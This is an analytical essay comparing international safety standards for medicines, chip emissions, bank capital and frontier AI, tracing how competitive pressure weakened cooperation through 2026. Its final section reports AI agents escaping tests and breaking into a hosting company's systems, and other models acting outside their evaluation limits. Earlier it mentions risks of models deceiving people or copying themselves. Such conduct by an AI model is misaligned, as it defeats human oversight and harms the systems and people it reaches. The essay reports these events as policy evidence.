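ICH also standardised the application file. Companies had been rearranging the same results to suit each regulator. In November 2000, ICH agreed on a Common Technical Document with five parts. The first contains each region's own forms, and the others cover summaries, manufacturing quality, animal studies and human trials. Europe and Japan made the format compulsory in July 2003. Regulators could still reject a drug that another had approved.

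Critics thought industry had too much influence. The companies held half of the founding seats and their federation ran the secretariat, while patients' and consumers' groups had no seats. In the early 2000s the British sociologists John Abraham and Tim Reed argued that ICH had relaxed some safety tests, including the rodent study it had shortened, and presented this as scientific progress. Defenders could reply that regulators had examined past results, that fewer animals suffered, and that only regulators could adopt the final text.

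The critics had a point about the choice of subjects. Companies gain from removing a test and rarely from adding one, so a body that they help to run is likely to spend more time removing duplicate tests than closing gaps in protection. Agreement among rivals is therefore poor evidence that a standard is strict enough, because firms from competing countries may share an interest in a lighter rule.

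ICH became an association under Swiss law in 2015 and opened its membership to more regulators. China's regulator joined in June 2017. The other members elected it to the management committee a year later and re-elected it in 2021 and in June 2024, the last time for a three-year term. Chinese and American regulators therefore kept writing drug-testing rules together through a trade war and years of disputes over technology.

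### Why medicines were easier

The American chip makers wanted a larger share of an existing market, and any share they gained in Japan had to come from a competitor. Under the drug guidelines, a company from any of the three regions saved money if one study would satisfy all three regulators, and no sales had to be divided up. The gains were probably unequal, since American and European companies sold more medicines abroad than Japanese ones did. But Japanese companies also hoped to export, and their government does not seem to have cared enough about the gap to reject the guidelines.

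Drug companies could also share safety data, such as the results of animal tests, with regulators without enabling a competitor to sell a copy, because a patent protects the drug itself. A chip maker's advantage lies largely in how it runs its factory, so an inspection could reveal more.

Nobody saw drug development as a contest with a single winner either. A successful Japanese heart drug would not keep an American cancer drug from succeeding. DRAM makers, by contrast, all sold much the same product, and their costs fell with experience, so the leader in one generation of chips had an advantage in the next. That made a permanent loss easier to imagine. American firms did lose most of the DRAM market, but they recovered by concentrating on microprocessors and other specialised chips.

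Medicines also have little military use, which may matter more than any of these differences. The comparison is uneven, because the chip case concerned market shares and the medicines case tests. The chip dispute can show how an industry becomes a security issue, but not whether the governments would have rejected a shared safety rule. The chip makers' later cooperation is better evidence on that question.

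### The chip makers agree on a rule

The two countries' chip industries set up the World Semiconductor Council under a new trade agreement in 1996, according to SIA's *The World Semiconductor Council* (2016). European, Korean and Taiwanese associations joined, and the Chinese association followed in 2006. The council sends its recommendations to a yearly meeting of the governments concerned. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) describes this meeting as a place to discuss subjects from encryption to the environment.

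In April 1999 the council's members agreed to cut their emissions of perfluorocompounds (PFCs) to at least 10 percent below the 1995 level by the end of 2010. Chip makers use these gases to etch circuits and clean equipment. According to edie's *Computer chip manufacturers to cut PFC emissions by 10 percent*, PFCs on average warm the climate about 10,000 times as much as carbon dioxide over a century, and they can stay in the atmosphere for thousands of years. The members made more than 90 percent of the world's chips, so few competitors could gain by staying out.

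A common starting year would have been unfair to newer producers. Korean and Taiwanese companies had used hardly any PFCs in 1995, and the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *International Activities* explains that the council gave them later baselines, 1997 for Korea and an average of 1997 and 1999 for Taiwan. The later baselines solved a problem of relative gains much as a side payment would have, but no one had to pay.

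EPA's *PFC Emission Reduction Partnership for the Semiconductor Industry* (2002) describes PFCs as "uniquely appropriate" for cooperation. The companies used the same kinds of gases and could approach the same equipment and chemical suppliers about reducing them. Each association had to meet the target as a whole, so no company had to show its rivals what happened in its own factories.

The council beat its target easily. Total emissions fell by 32 percent, according to the SIA announcement in Silicon Semiconductor's *Global semiconductor industry exceeds goal to reduce greenhouse gases*. The Japanese electronics association JEITA reported a 50.6 percent cut in Japan. The large margin suggests that the original goal was modest, and the figures come from the industry itself. SIA's *GAMS Outcomes* records that one region once supplied wrong data, which made a fall in the emission rate look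 like a rise until the council corrected it. The American association was also about to adopt a reporting method different from everyone else's, which made comparison harder.

The 1999 agreement shows that chip makers from recently hostile industries could agree on a common rule, even though their products were militarily important. But it came after the American industry had recovered and the fear of Japan had faded, so it is weak evidence that such a rule can survive a perceived race.

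Cooperation has faced a harder test since China joined the council. American and Chinese delegations both attended its thirtieth meeting in Geneva in June 2026, despite American controls on selling advanced chips to China. The World Semiconductor Council (2026) reaffirmed a voluntary goal of raising its PFC reduction rate from 82.6 percent in 2022 to 85 percent by 2030. It also asked governments to exempt some of the industry's other chemicals from restrictions, so rival chip makers, like rival drug companies, can cooperate to keep regulation light. The council plans to publish combined emissions figures for all six associations, and only five of them had contributed data on workplace safety and health. A government could not use any of this to judge how close a rival was to making a better chip.

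## Bank capital rules since 1987: a safety standard under competitive pressure

Bank regulators agreed on a common safety rule while American fear of Japan was still strong, and partly because of it, whereas chip makers agreed to limit their emissions only after that fear had faded. American and British officials thought Japanese banks were winning business by holding too little capital, and they pressed Japan to accept a minimum. The rule has lasted almost four decades, but since 2024 some of the governments behind it have delayed or weakened its latest version, often because others were doing the same.

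### Why a safer bank can lose business

A bank's capital is the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Suppose two banks each lend 100. Bank A funds its loans with 8 of capital and 92 of deposits, and Bank B uses 3 of capital and 97 of deposits. If each bank loses 5 on its loans, A still has 3 of capital, but B owes its depositors 2 more than its remaining loans are worth.

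A capital requirement pushes B to become more like A, which costs B's owners money. Suppose deposits cost 4 percent a year and A charges borrowers 5 percent. On every 100 it lends, A earns 5, pays 3.68 to depositors and keeps 1.32, a return of 16.5 percent on its capital. B can give its owners the same return while charging only about 4.4 percent. Borrowers who care about price will choose B. If B is foreign and its government allows thinner capital, A's government may decide that its stricter rule is driving business abroad.

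The example exaggerates the gap, because owners should accept a lower return from a safer bank and depositors should demand a higher one from a riskier bank. But depositors have little reason to care about the risk if their government will rescue them. An article from the Cato Institute describes capital rules as a solution to the problems this safety net creates.

A government that tries to win back business by lowering its capital requirement puts the same pressure on other governments. This is a race to the bottom, in which governments loosen rules because each fears losing business to the others.

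### The threat behind the 1988 accord

Many large American banks were in danger after 1982, when Mexico and other developing countries could not repay their loans. The nine largest had lent such countries more than twice their own capital. In 1983 Congress gave the International Monetary Fund more money to deal with the crisis, a step critics called a bailout of the banks. Congress also told regulators to set firm capital minimums and to seek similar ones abroad. American bankers complained that stricter rules at home would help their foreign competitors. Japanese banks captured over a third of international lending during the 1980s, and by American measures many had capital equal to 3 percent or less of their assets.

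The Basel Committee, a group of central bankers and bank supervisors from twelve countries that meets in Switzerland, was the obvious place to settle this. Its members couldn't agree on what counted as capital. West Germany wanted a strict definition based on shareholders' money, while Japanese banks relied on large unrealised gains on shares they had bought years before.

In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England stopped waiting and published a joint standard of their own. They implicitly threatened to make foreign banks meet it before expanding in either country. A bank that could not grow in New York or London would struggle to compete internationally. Japan had been able to refuse a common rule and carry on as before, but now its banks might lose access to the two most important markets if it refused. This worse alternative made an unequal deal easier to accept,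 as Lieshout's objection to Grieco implies.

Japan changed its position and agreed during 1987. The committee settled on a draft in December and published the final accord in July 1988. By the end of 1992, international banks had to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets, and at least half of it had to be core capital, mainly shareholders' money and retained profits. Loans to companies counted in full, most home mortgages counted at half their value, and loans to rich countries' governments could count as zero. A bank with 100 in each category therefore had risk-weighted assets of 150 and needed at least 12 in capital.

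Japan also won a concession that let its banks count 45 percent of their unrealised gains on shares towards the half of required capital that did not have to be core capital. This made the rule easier to accept but weakened it as a safety measure. Tokyo share prices fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and the summer of 1992, and much of this capital disappeared when the banks needed it.

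### A shared gain or a bill for Japan?

Kapstein's *Supervising International Banks* (1991) is associated with the view that the accord was a joint response to a shared danger. Banks in different countries lend to each other, so bank failures in one country can spread to others, and the debt crisis had shown how little protection they had. The average capital ratio of large banks in the committee's member countries rose from 9.3 percent in 1988 to 11.2 percent in 1996, though some of them might have raised capital without the accord.

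Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, argue that domestic politics drove the accord. Politicians sometimes propose an international rule to escape a dilemma at home, and they may design it to shift costs onto foreigners. American voters wanted stricter regulation after the debt crisis, and American banks didn't want to lose business as a result. A rule that also bound Japanese banks partly satisfied both. Oatley and Nabors point out that agreement came only after the United States had used its financial power to remove the option of keeping the status quo. That pressure should have been unnecessary if everyone had expected to gain.

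Their argument explains the timing well, but a threat doesn't prove that the rule left Japan worse off, since governments in a trust dilemma may still need a push before any of them will move first. The economist John Wagster found from bank share prices during the negotiations that Japanese banks' shareholders gained, which is hard to reconcile with a large transfer away from them. The accord also spread well beyond the countries the United States had pressed. Bryce Quillin notes that more than 100 countries had implemented it by the late 1990s, although it had no enforcement mechanism and nobody had campaigned systematically for its adoption. Banks and regulators wanted others to see that they met it.

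The accord's wide adoption did not mean that it made banks safer. The Cato Institute's *International Banking Regulation* argues that the accord failed to put banks from different countries on equal competitive terms and encouraged banks to take more risk without adding capital. A loan to a struggling company required the same capital as a loan to a sound one but paid more interest, so a bank could increase its risk and its profits while its official capital ratio stayed the same.

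Both accounts are probably right in part. The debt crisis explains why regulators wanted more capital, and rivalry with Japan explains why the Americans insisted that foreign banks hold it too. Concern about relative gains therefore helped create this standard, much as Germany's wish to break Marconi's monopoly helped create the radio convention. But a government with this motive supports the rule only while it thinks the rule costs its rivals' banks at least as much as its own.

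### Waiting for the Americans

The committee replaced the accord with a more complicated version in 2004 and began a third, Basel III, after the financial crisis of 2008. It agreed on the last large part in December 2017. One aim was to limit how far banks could use their own computer models to calculate the capital they need. Under the "output floor", a bank's risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. Another part covers trading, where banks hold shares, bonds and derivatives that can lose value quickly. The committee's members promised to apply the trading rules by January 2022, then postponed the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

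They missed that date too. *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, dates the first full American proposal to July 2023. The proposal would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by about 16 percent, and the banks campaigned hard against it. Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, complained that his bank would have to hold about 30 percent more capital than a European one. The regulators never finalized that version.

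The EU had prepared for American delay. Its 2024 banking law let the European Commission postpone the trading rules for up to two years, and amend them for up to three, if other countries fell behind or departed from the standard. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) describes how it used these powers. By June 2024 Japan and Canada had applied the trading rules, but the United States had not made clear when or how it would. The Commission therefore postponed the EU's rules, and did so again a year later.

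Britain was also waiting. MNI's *BOE* (2025), a financial news report, quotes the British regulator as saying that a further delay would allow time for "greater clarity" about American plans. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026), which contains the final British rules, also gives competitiveness and growth as reasons for the delay.

| Date | Decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
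| **July 2024** | EU postpones trading rules to January 2026 | No clear American rules or timetable |
| **September 2024** | Britain postpones the whole package to January 2026 | Responses to its consultation |
| **January 2025** | Britain postpones the package to January 2027 | Uncertainty about other countries, especially the United States; competitiveness and growth |
| **June 2025** | EU postpones trading rules to January 2027 | Lack of progress elsewhere |
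| **January 2026** | Britain confirms January 2027 but gives banks' trading models until 2028 | Continued uncertainty about other countries' timing |
| **March 2026** | United States proposes a weaker version | Overlapping rules, the cost of credit, and lending moving outside banks |
| **June 2026** | EU offsets increases in trading requirements until the end of 2029 | Delays and departures from the standard, particularly in the United States |

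The Commission had used up its power to postpone the new rules, so its June 2026 decision gave banks a "multiplier" instead. If the rules would raise a bank's trading requirement from 100 to 130, the bank can multiply the new figure by about 0.77 and stay at 100. Each bank's multiplier changes every three months, and only banks facing an increase can use it. The Commission also relaxed particular rules to match other countries' departures from the standard, including departures that had not yet happened but were "extremely likely".

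The European Commission said in *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* that it aimed to keep European banks competitive while maintaining its commitment to Basel. AFME (2026), the lobby for large banks in Europe's financial markets, welcomed the multiplier, but the EU's choices fit a real fear of competition better than a general wish to please banks, with foreign delay as an excuse. The EU had applied the rest of Basel III in January 2025, with some concessions, when the United States had applied none of the 2017 package. The Commission explained that banks can easily sell trading services across borders. Most household and small-business lending is local, so strict rules there lose a country less business.

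British regulators conceded other points but rejected banks' requests to exempt a list of unusual trading products from an extra capital charge, because an exemption could leave real risks with no capital behind them. The EU suspended a similar charge on certain products for three years. Britain also kept 2030 as the date for full implementation by shortening the transition.

### A weaker version in Washington

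The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026) records the debate on the American proposals of March 2026. Staff estimated that the proposals would cut the largest banks' requirements for common equity, the strongest form of capital, by 2.4 percent, or by 4.8 percent when combined with planned changes to stress tests. Another recent rule change would bring the total reduction across the banking system to about $117 billion, a little under 6 percent.

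Michael Barr, who had led work on the 2023 proposal, voted against the later one. He counted more than 20 significant places where its rules were weaker than Basel's and feared that they "could trigger a race to the bottom on standards". For example, the proposal dropped Basel's output floor. Suppose a bank only trades, and its capital requirement is 100 under the standard formula but 50 under its own model. Basel's floor would make it hold 72.5, while the American proposal would let it hold 50. If its model produced a requirement of 120, the proposal would let it use the formula's 100. Barr expected other countries to copy this.

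Staff told Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, that the proposal as a whole was still stricter than Basel. The proposal did not let the largest banks use their own models for ordinary credit risk, which Basel allows within limits. Staff expected requirements to stay at least as strict as before the pandemic and any rise in the risk of bank failures to be immaterial. Barr's warning and the staff's defence can both be correct, because a country can be strict overall and still set a loose example in the part of banking that moves most easily across borders.

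The Americans mostly gave domestic reasons for the cuts. Bowman mentioned competitiveness, but she and her colleagues talked more about duplicated rules and mortgages moving to less regulated lenders. They did not cite European or British delay as a justification. Bowman also said that she would question American membership of the Basel Committee if it demanded "blind adherence" without regard to national differences. Lisa Cook, another governor, saw membership as a way to let American banks compete on equal terms.

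The influence therefore ran mainly from the United States to Europe, though American banks' complaints about lighter European rules created some pressure in the other direction. The United States, the largest player, hesitated for its own reasons, and the others treated its hesitation as a competitive threat. This race to the bottom was less symmetrical than the usual kind, in which governments undercut each other in turn.

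In early December 2026 the American rules were still unfinished. Schroeder (2026) reports in *Bowman*, for Reuters, that Bowman expected a final vote before the end of the year. Britain's package was due to start on 1 January 2027. The EU's trading rules, with their multiplier, were due to start the same day unless the European Parliament or the member governments had objected. Business Quarter's *Bank proposes lower capital requirements for lenders* (2026) reports that the Bank of England had also proposed lower requirements for large lenders that mainly serve Britain. Foreign competition probably explains less of that proposal, since those lenders do most of their business at home.

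The standard has not collapsed. *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*, from the financial firms' association ORX, lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland among the places that have implemented Basel III. But moving early has been difficult. In February 2025, Canada's regulator postponed further increases in its output floor until further notice.

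### What a large market can enforce

In 1987 the United States and Britain controlled access to markets that Japanese banks needed, and both wanted a stricter rule. By 2024 the United States, which had the most power to enforce the standard, was delaying it. The EU could have tried to make American banks meet Basel's trading rules as a condition of doing business in Europe, but it relaxed its own rules instead. Restricting American banks would have risked retaliation and deprived European companies of services they use.

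Breaches of the Basel standards were easy to detect, but verification supports a standard only if somebody is willing to act on the findings. Governments publish their rules, and the Basel Committee checks them against the agreed text and grades them. In 2014 it rated the EU's rules "materially non-compliant", with no formal penalty. Everyone could also see who was late with the trading rules, which gave the others a reason to wait.

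Governments do not seem to have seen foreign banks as a military threat. Ordinary commercial pressure was enough to weaken the capital rules, so a weakened standard does not by itself show that states believed they were in a race. The same caution applies to interpreting governments' decisions to delay AI rules on grounds of competitiveness.

Bank regulators also have an advantage that frontier AI regulators lack, because banks fail often enough to show which rules matter. About 500 American banks failed between 2008 and 2014. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after losing heavily on bonds. American rules had let banks of its size leave some of those losses out of their capital until they sold the bonds. The bank's failure made that exemption hard to defend. The package of March 2026 lowers requirements overall, but it would make banks with at least $100 billion in assets count such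 losses after a five-year transition. Regulators may learn similar lessons about particular safeguards from smaller AI accidents, but they have no record of AI catastrophes from which to estimate how much protection they lose by loosening a rule.

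## AI summits, safety institutes and domestic rules, 2023 to 2026

Between 2023 and 2026, governments produced a series of declarations on frontier AI, a network of testing institutes and, in the European Union, one broad binding law. They have never agreed on anything as definite as the 8 percent minimum in bank regulation, which let anyone see when a country fell below it. Cooperation on AI could therefore weaken without any country breaking a rule, because one year's declaration might omit a promise made in the previous one.

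### Bletchley and Seoul

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, as participants. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether or not anyone intended it. They agreed to study the risks together, support an international research network and meet again in 2024. They left each government free to choose its own policies and only encouraged developers to explain how they would measure and limit dangerous capabilities.

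On the second day of the first summit, a smaller group discussed safety testing. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), ten countries, the EU and ten companies recognised that governments and developers should work together on it. China was not among them. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, had said beforehand that it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions among like-minded countries. So the practice of making general statements with China but doing practical work without it began at this summit, when the American government still favoured safety rules.

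The same ten countries and the EU met in Seoul in May 2024 and agreed to build a network of publicly backed safety institutes. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists what they might share, including information on what models could do, records of accidents, and tests. Rivals would withhold this kind of information in the fourth step of the chain from an economic lead to a refused rule, but these friendly states were willing to exchange it "as appropriate".

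At the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from a larger group of 27 countries and the EU, again without China, made the most specific promise of the series. In the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they planned to identify thresholds at which two kinds of risk would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. The first risk was that a model might help a non-state actor make chemical or biological weapons. The second was that a model might evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

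Sixteen companies, including the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a parallel promise in Seoul to publish their own thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

An agreed threshold would have been the closest thing in AI to the 8 percent minimum capital ratio for banks. It would also have given governments a clear line between compliance and breach, which made full safety stable in the worked example with two options.

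### Paris

France held the next summit in February 2025. The final statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada published with its list of signatories, contains no thresholds, despite the governments' earlier promise, and no plan to define severe risks. It also does not use the word "catastrophic". In one short paragraph on safety, the signatories praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity". Most of the rest concerned access to AI, jobs, energy and help for developing countries.

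The evidence doesn't show that anyone dropped the thresholds to help French companies, though a commercial motive is easy to suspect. President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to announce new investments and declared "We're in the race", as Newsday (2025) reported. But he also called for global rules on AI, and a broader agenda suited the many countries that had no frontier laboratory.

China signed the statement, while the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance explained the American approach in a speech to the summit, saying that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Spectator's *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*. The first two of the four priorities listed in Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities*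 (2025) were to make American AI the global gold standard and to avoid excessive regulation. Vance also said that the United States led in AI and that the administration planned to "keep it that way", according to the Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*.

This is the language of a perceived race, although the rules Vance criticised were mainly European. He accused foreign governments of "tightening the screws" on American technology firms. He also suspected that large companies asked for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors, a domestic objection that would apply even if China had no AI industry. Many summaries omit his qualification, quoted in The Daily Signal (2025), that his position didn't mean "that all concerns about safety go out the window".

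The American refusal is weaker evidence of lost cooperation than it seems, because the text no longer contained the provisions that would have constrained anyone. Britain's refusal is weaker evidence still. A spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The spokesman also said, "This is not about the U.S." If he meant what he said, Britain refused partly because the statement did too little about danger. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* inferred a different motive, that Britain would pursue growth through lighter regulation, as the United States was doing.

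### New names for the institutes

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, technology secretary Peter Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, and *Computing* reported that it would no longer work on bias or free speech. The title of the government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, links the change to growth, but Kyle did not say that rivalry with another country required it.

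Britain continued to study dangerous models. In a statement to Parliament, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said the institute would test models wherever they came from and share its research with allies. The AI Security Institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

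The American institute changed more. The Biden administration had created it within the government's standards agency around the time of the Bletchley summit. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He kept the institute's voluntary testing of models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, but added two tasks that treat standards as part of an international contest. The centre would help ensure American dominance of international AI standards and guard American technology against foreign rules it considered burdensome.

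The two institutes kept working together. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that both had tested its systems for security weaknesses, and that the American centre had found flaws that could have let an attacker take control of a user's session with ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a person's behalf. The wider network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024, also continued. In July 2025 several members published a third joint exercise, which tested whether AI agents leaked sensitive information or could help with fraud and cyberattacks.

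In December 2025 the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American administration disliked. That may be why the members chose it, though it also describes their work fairly well. So far, cooperation seems to have suffered less in the technical work than in what governments might do with it, because no member has promised to hold back a model that fails a joint test.

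### New Delhi

India hosted the fourth summit, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. The United States, Britain and China endorsed its declaration, along with more than 80 other countries and international organisations. Most of the text dealt with spreading the benefits of AI through shared resources, skills and economic growth. On security, governments supported voluntary measures led by industry and agreed that they needed to understand the subject better, but they did not revive the thresholds from Seoul.

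Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said in New Delhi that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and that bureaucracy and central control would get in the way of AI's benefits. The United States could still sign the declaration because the text created no such control.

| Summit | United States | Britain | China | Most demanding promise on frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
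| **Bletchley, November 2023** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Study the risks together and hold further summits |
| **Seoul ministers, May 2024** | Signed | Signed | Did not sign | Try to propose thresholds for severe risk before the next summit |
| **Paris, February 2025** | Did not sign | Did not sign | Signed | Note earlier voluntary commitments |
| **New Delhi, February 2026** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Support voluntary measures by industry |

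The promises made at the summits were strongest in Seoul, where China did not sign, and weaker at both later summits, regardless of who signed. A count of signatures would instead suggest that cooperation collapsed in Paris and recovered a year later.

### American rules

The United States began to regulate frontier AI two days before the Bletchley summit opened. In an executive order of October 2023, President Joe Biden required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training and share the results of safety tests. The reporting rule at first applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The rule covered the kind of information that an international standard would need.

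President Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. He had promised to do so during the campaign, when the Republican platform accused Biden of hindering innovation and imposing left-wing ideas. Three days later Trump signed a new order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Competition was therefore one stated reason for the change, and the party's dislike of regulation and of its opponents' politics was another. The change also came about because voters replaced officials who had supported the reporting rule with people who had always opposed it, not because its supporters had started to fear China and changed their minds.

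The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 is the clearest official statement of a perceived race. Its title begins "Winning the Race", and it says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan reflects a belief in a large winner's advantage, since it says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It also says that international bodies have promoted burdensome rules and that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for surveillance. This comes close to the third step in the chain, in which officials see a shared rule as a handicap or a rival's trick.

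The same plan called for more research on understanding and controlling AI systems, and for government tests of frontier models for national security risks. It apparently did not treat all safety work as slowing the country down. It objected mainly to rules that might let others decide when American firms had done enough on safety.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state rules on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who led the effort in the Senate, argued that a patchwork of state laws would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many Republicans cared more about protecting children and artists, or about states' rights, than about Cruz's argument.

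Trump then acted without Congress, writing in a December 2025 executive order that the United States was in a race with "adversaries" and that its companies had to be free of cumbersome regulation to win. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and he threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so states could keep enforcing theirs unless a court stopped them. Three months earlier, California, home to most of the leading American laboratories, had passed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

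Congress had still not passed a general AI law by late September 2026, but the administration had become less hands-off than its speeches implied. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) describes a pre-release review of new models that was called "voluntary" but was forceful in practice. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. The shutdown is hard to reconcile with the view that any delay hands the lead to China. But it doesn't show support for a shared standard, since the United States kept the decision to itself.

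### Europe delays part of its law

The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties were to start in stages over the next three years. European leaders were already worried about falling behind. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that complex regulation was holding back European technology companies. At the Paris summit the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI had to be safe but also that "we have to cut red tape and we will". That week the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law on who should pay for harm caused by AI. It said it saw no prospect of agreement, so a competitive motive is plausible but only inferred.

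In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act and argued that the rules threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Commission publicly refused. Four months later it proposed a delay for one large part of the law, the rules on "high-risk" uses such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments reached a provisional agreement in May 2026 on these dates:

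| Part of the AI Act | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| **High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit** | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| **High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices** | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| **Duties on developers of general-purpose models** | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| **Commission's power to enforce those duties** | August 2026 | Unchanged |

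The Commission gave competitiveness as a reason for the delay and presented it as part of a wider effort to simplify digital rules. It also had a practical reason, since European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance. The original proposal tied the start of the rules to the arrival of those standards, with a final deadline, which suggests that this reason was genuine. But the package also lightened other duties unrelated to the late standards, so the practical reason does not explain all of the changes.

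The delay resembles the EU's treatment of bank trading rules, which also involved commercial competition without any talk of a single winner. But while the EU relaxed bank rules for the business that moves most easily across borders, it postponed AI rules for uses that take place largely in Europe and kept those for general-purpose models, whose developers compete worldwide. A simple race to the bottom would have led the EU to postpone the rules for general-purpose models instead.

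### China and the World AI Cooperation Organization

China has regulated AI more directly than the United States, though its rules deal largely with content and information. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) mentions rules on algorithms, training data and labels for AI-generated material. China has also softened some of its plans. Its rules for generative AI, published in July 2023, were looser than the April draft, which had held companies responsible for the accuracy of their training data. In 2025 the government left a general AI law out of its annual legislative plan after including it for two years. Observers often attribute such changes to a wish to help Chinese companies catch up. That inference is reasonable because officials say they want to balance development and security, but they have not named competition with the United States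 as the reason.

China moved from signing other countries' declarations to building its own organisation. In July 2025, three days after the American Action Plan appeared, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world body for AI cooperation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Representatives of 29 countries signed the body's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). The members include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Ethiopia (China Economic Review, *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations*, 2026), but no major Western democracy.

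The new body has its headquarters in Shanghai and is independent of the United Nations, though its members promised to uphold the purposes of the UN Charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), called it a "natural development" of an initiative that President Xi Jinping announced in 2023. The agreement's stated aim of "beneficial, safe and fair" AI is much broader than testing frontier models, and Xinhua's accounts of the agreement mention no tests or inspections.

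Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the needs of developing countries, and promised 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years. Training and access to technology give poorer countries a reason to join, like the side payments Grieco describes. They also give China influence over any rules the members later write. A government could want both, so the launch is weak evidence that China saw safety cooperation as a weapon. But it leaves the two leading AI powers in separate groups, because China is not in the network of testing institutes and the United States is not in the Shanghai organisation.

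### The United Nations in September 2026

The United Nations is the obvious place for the two groups to meet. In September 2025 Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies" to control AI centrally, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly still began a global dialogue on AI governance the next day. In February 2026 it approved the members of a new scientific panel, with the United States voting against.

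American officials increasingly gave growth as their reason. In June 2026 Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity to a meeting of partner countries. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes him as saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

A series of accidents then made that position harder to defend. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that they took about 17,600 actions there over five days. Anthropic found four cases in which its own models had reached outside systems during similar tests. Researchers also found Google's Gemini and the Chinese model Kimi-K3 acting outside the limits of their evaluations.

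The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements by world leaders at the General Assembly that September mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. Guterres called for an international framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Trump told the assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling the technology, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). He promised to encourage AI, "not rein it in", while watching it closely. His social media post "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" expressed a belief in a winner's advantage.

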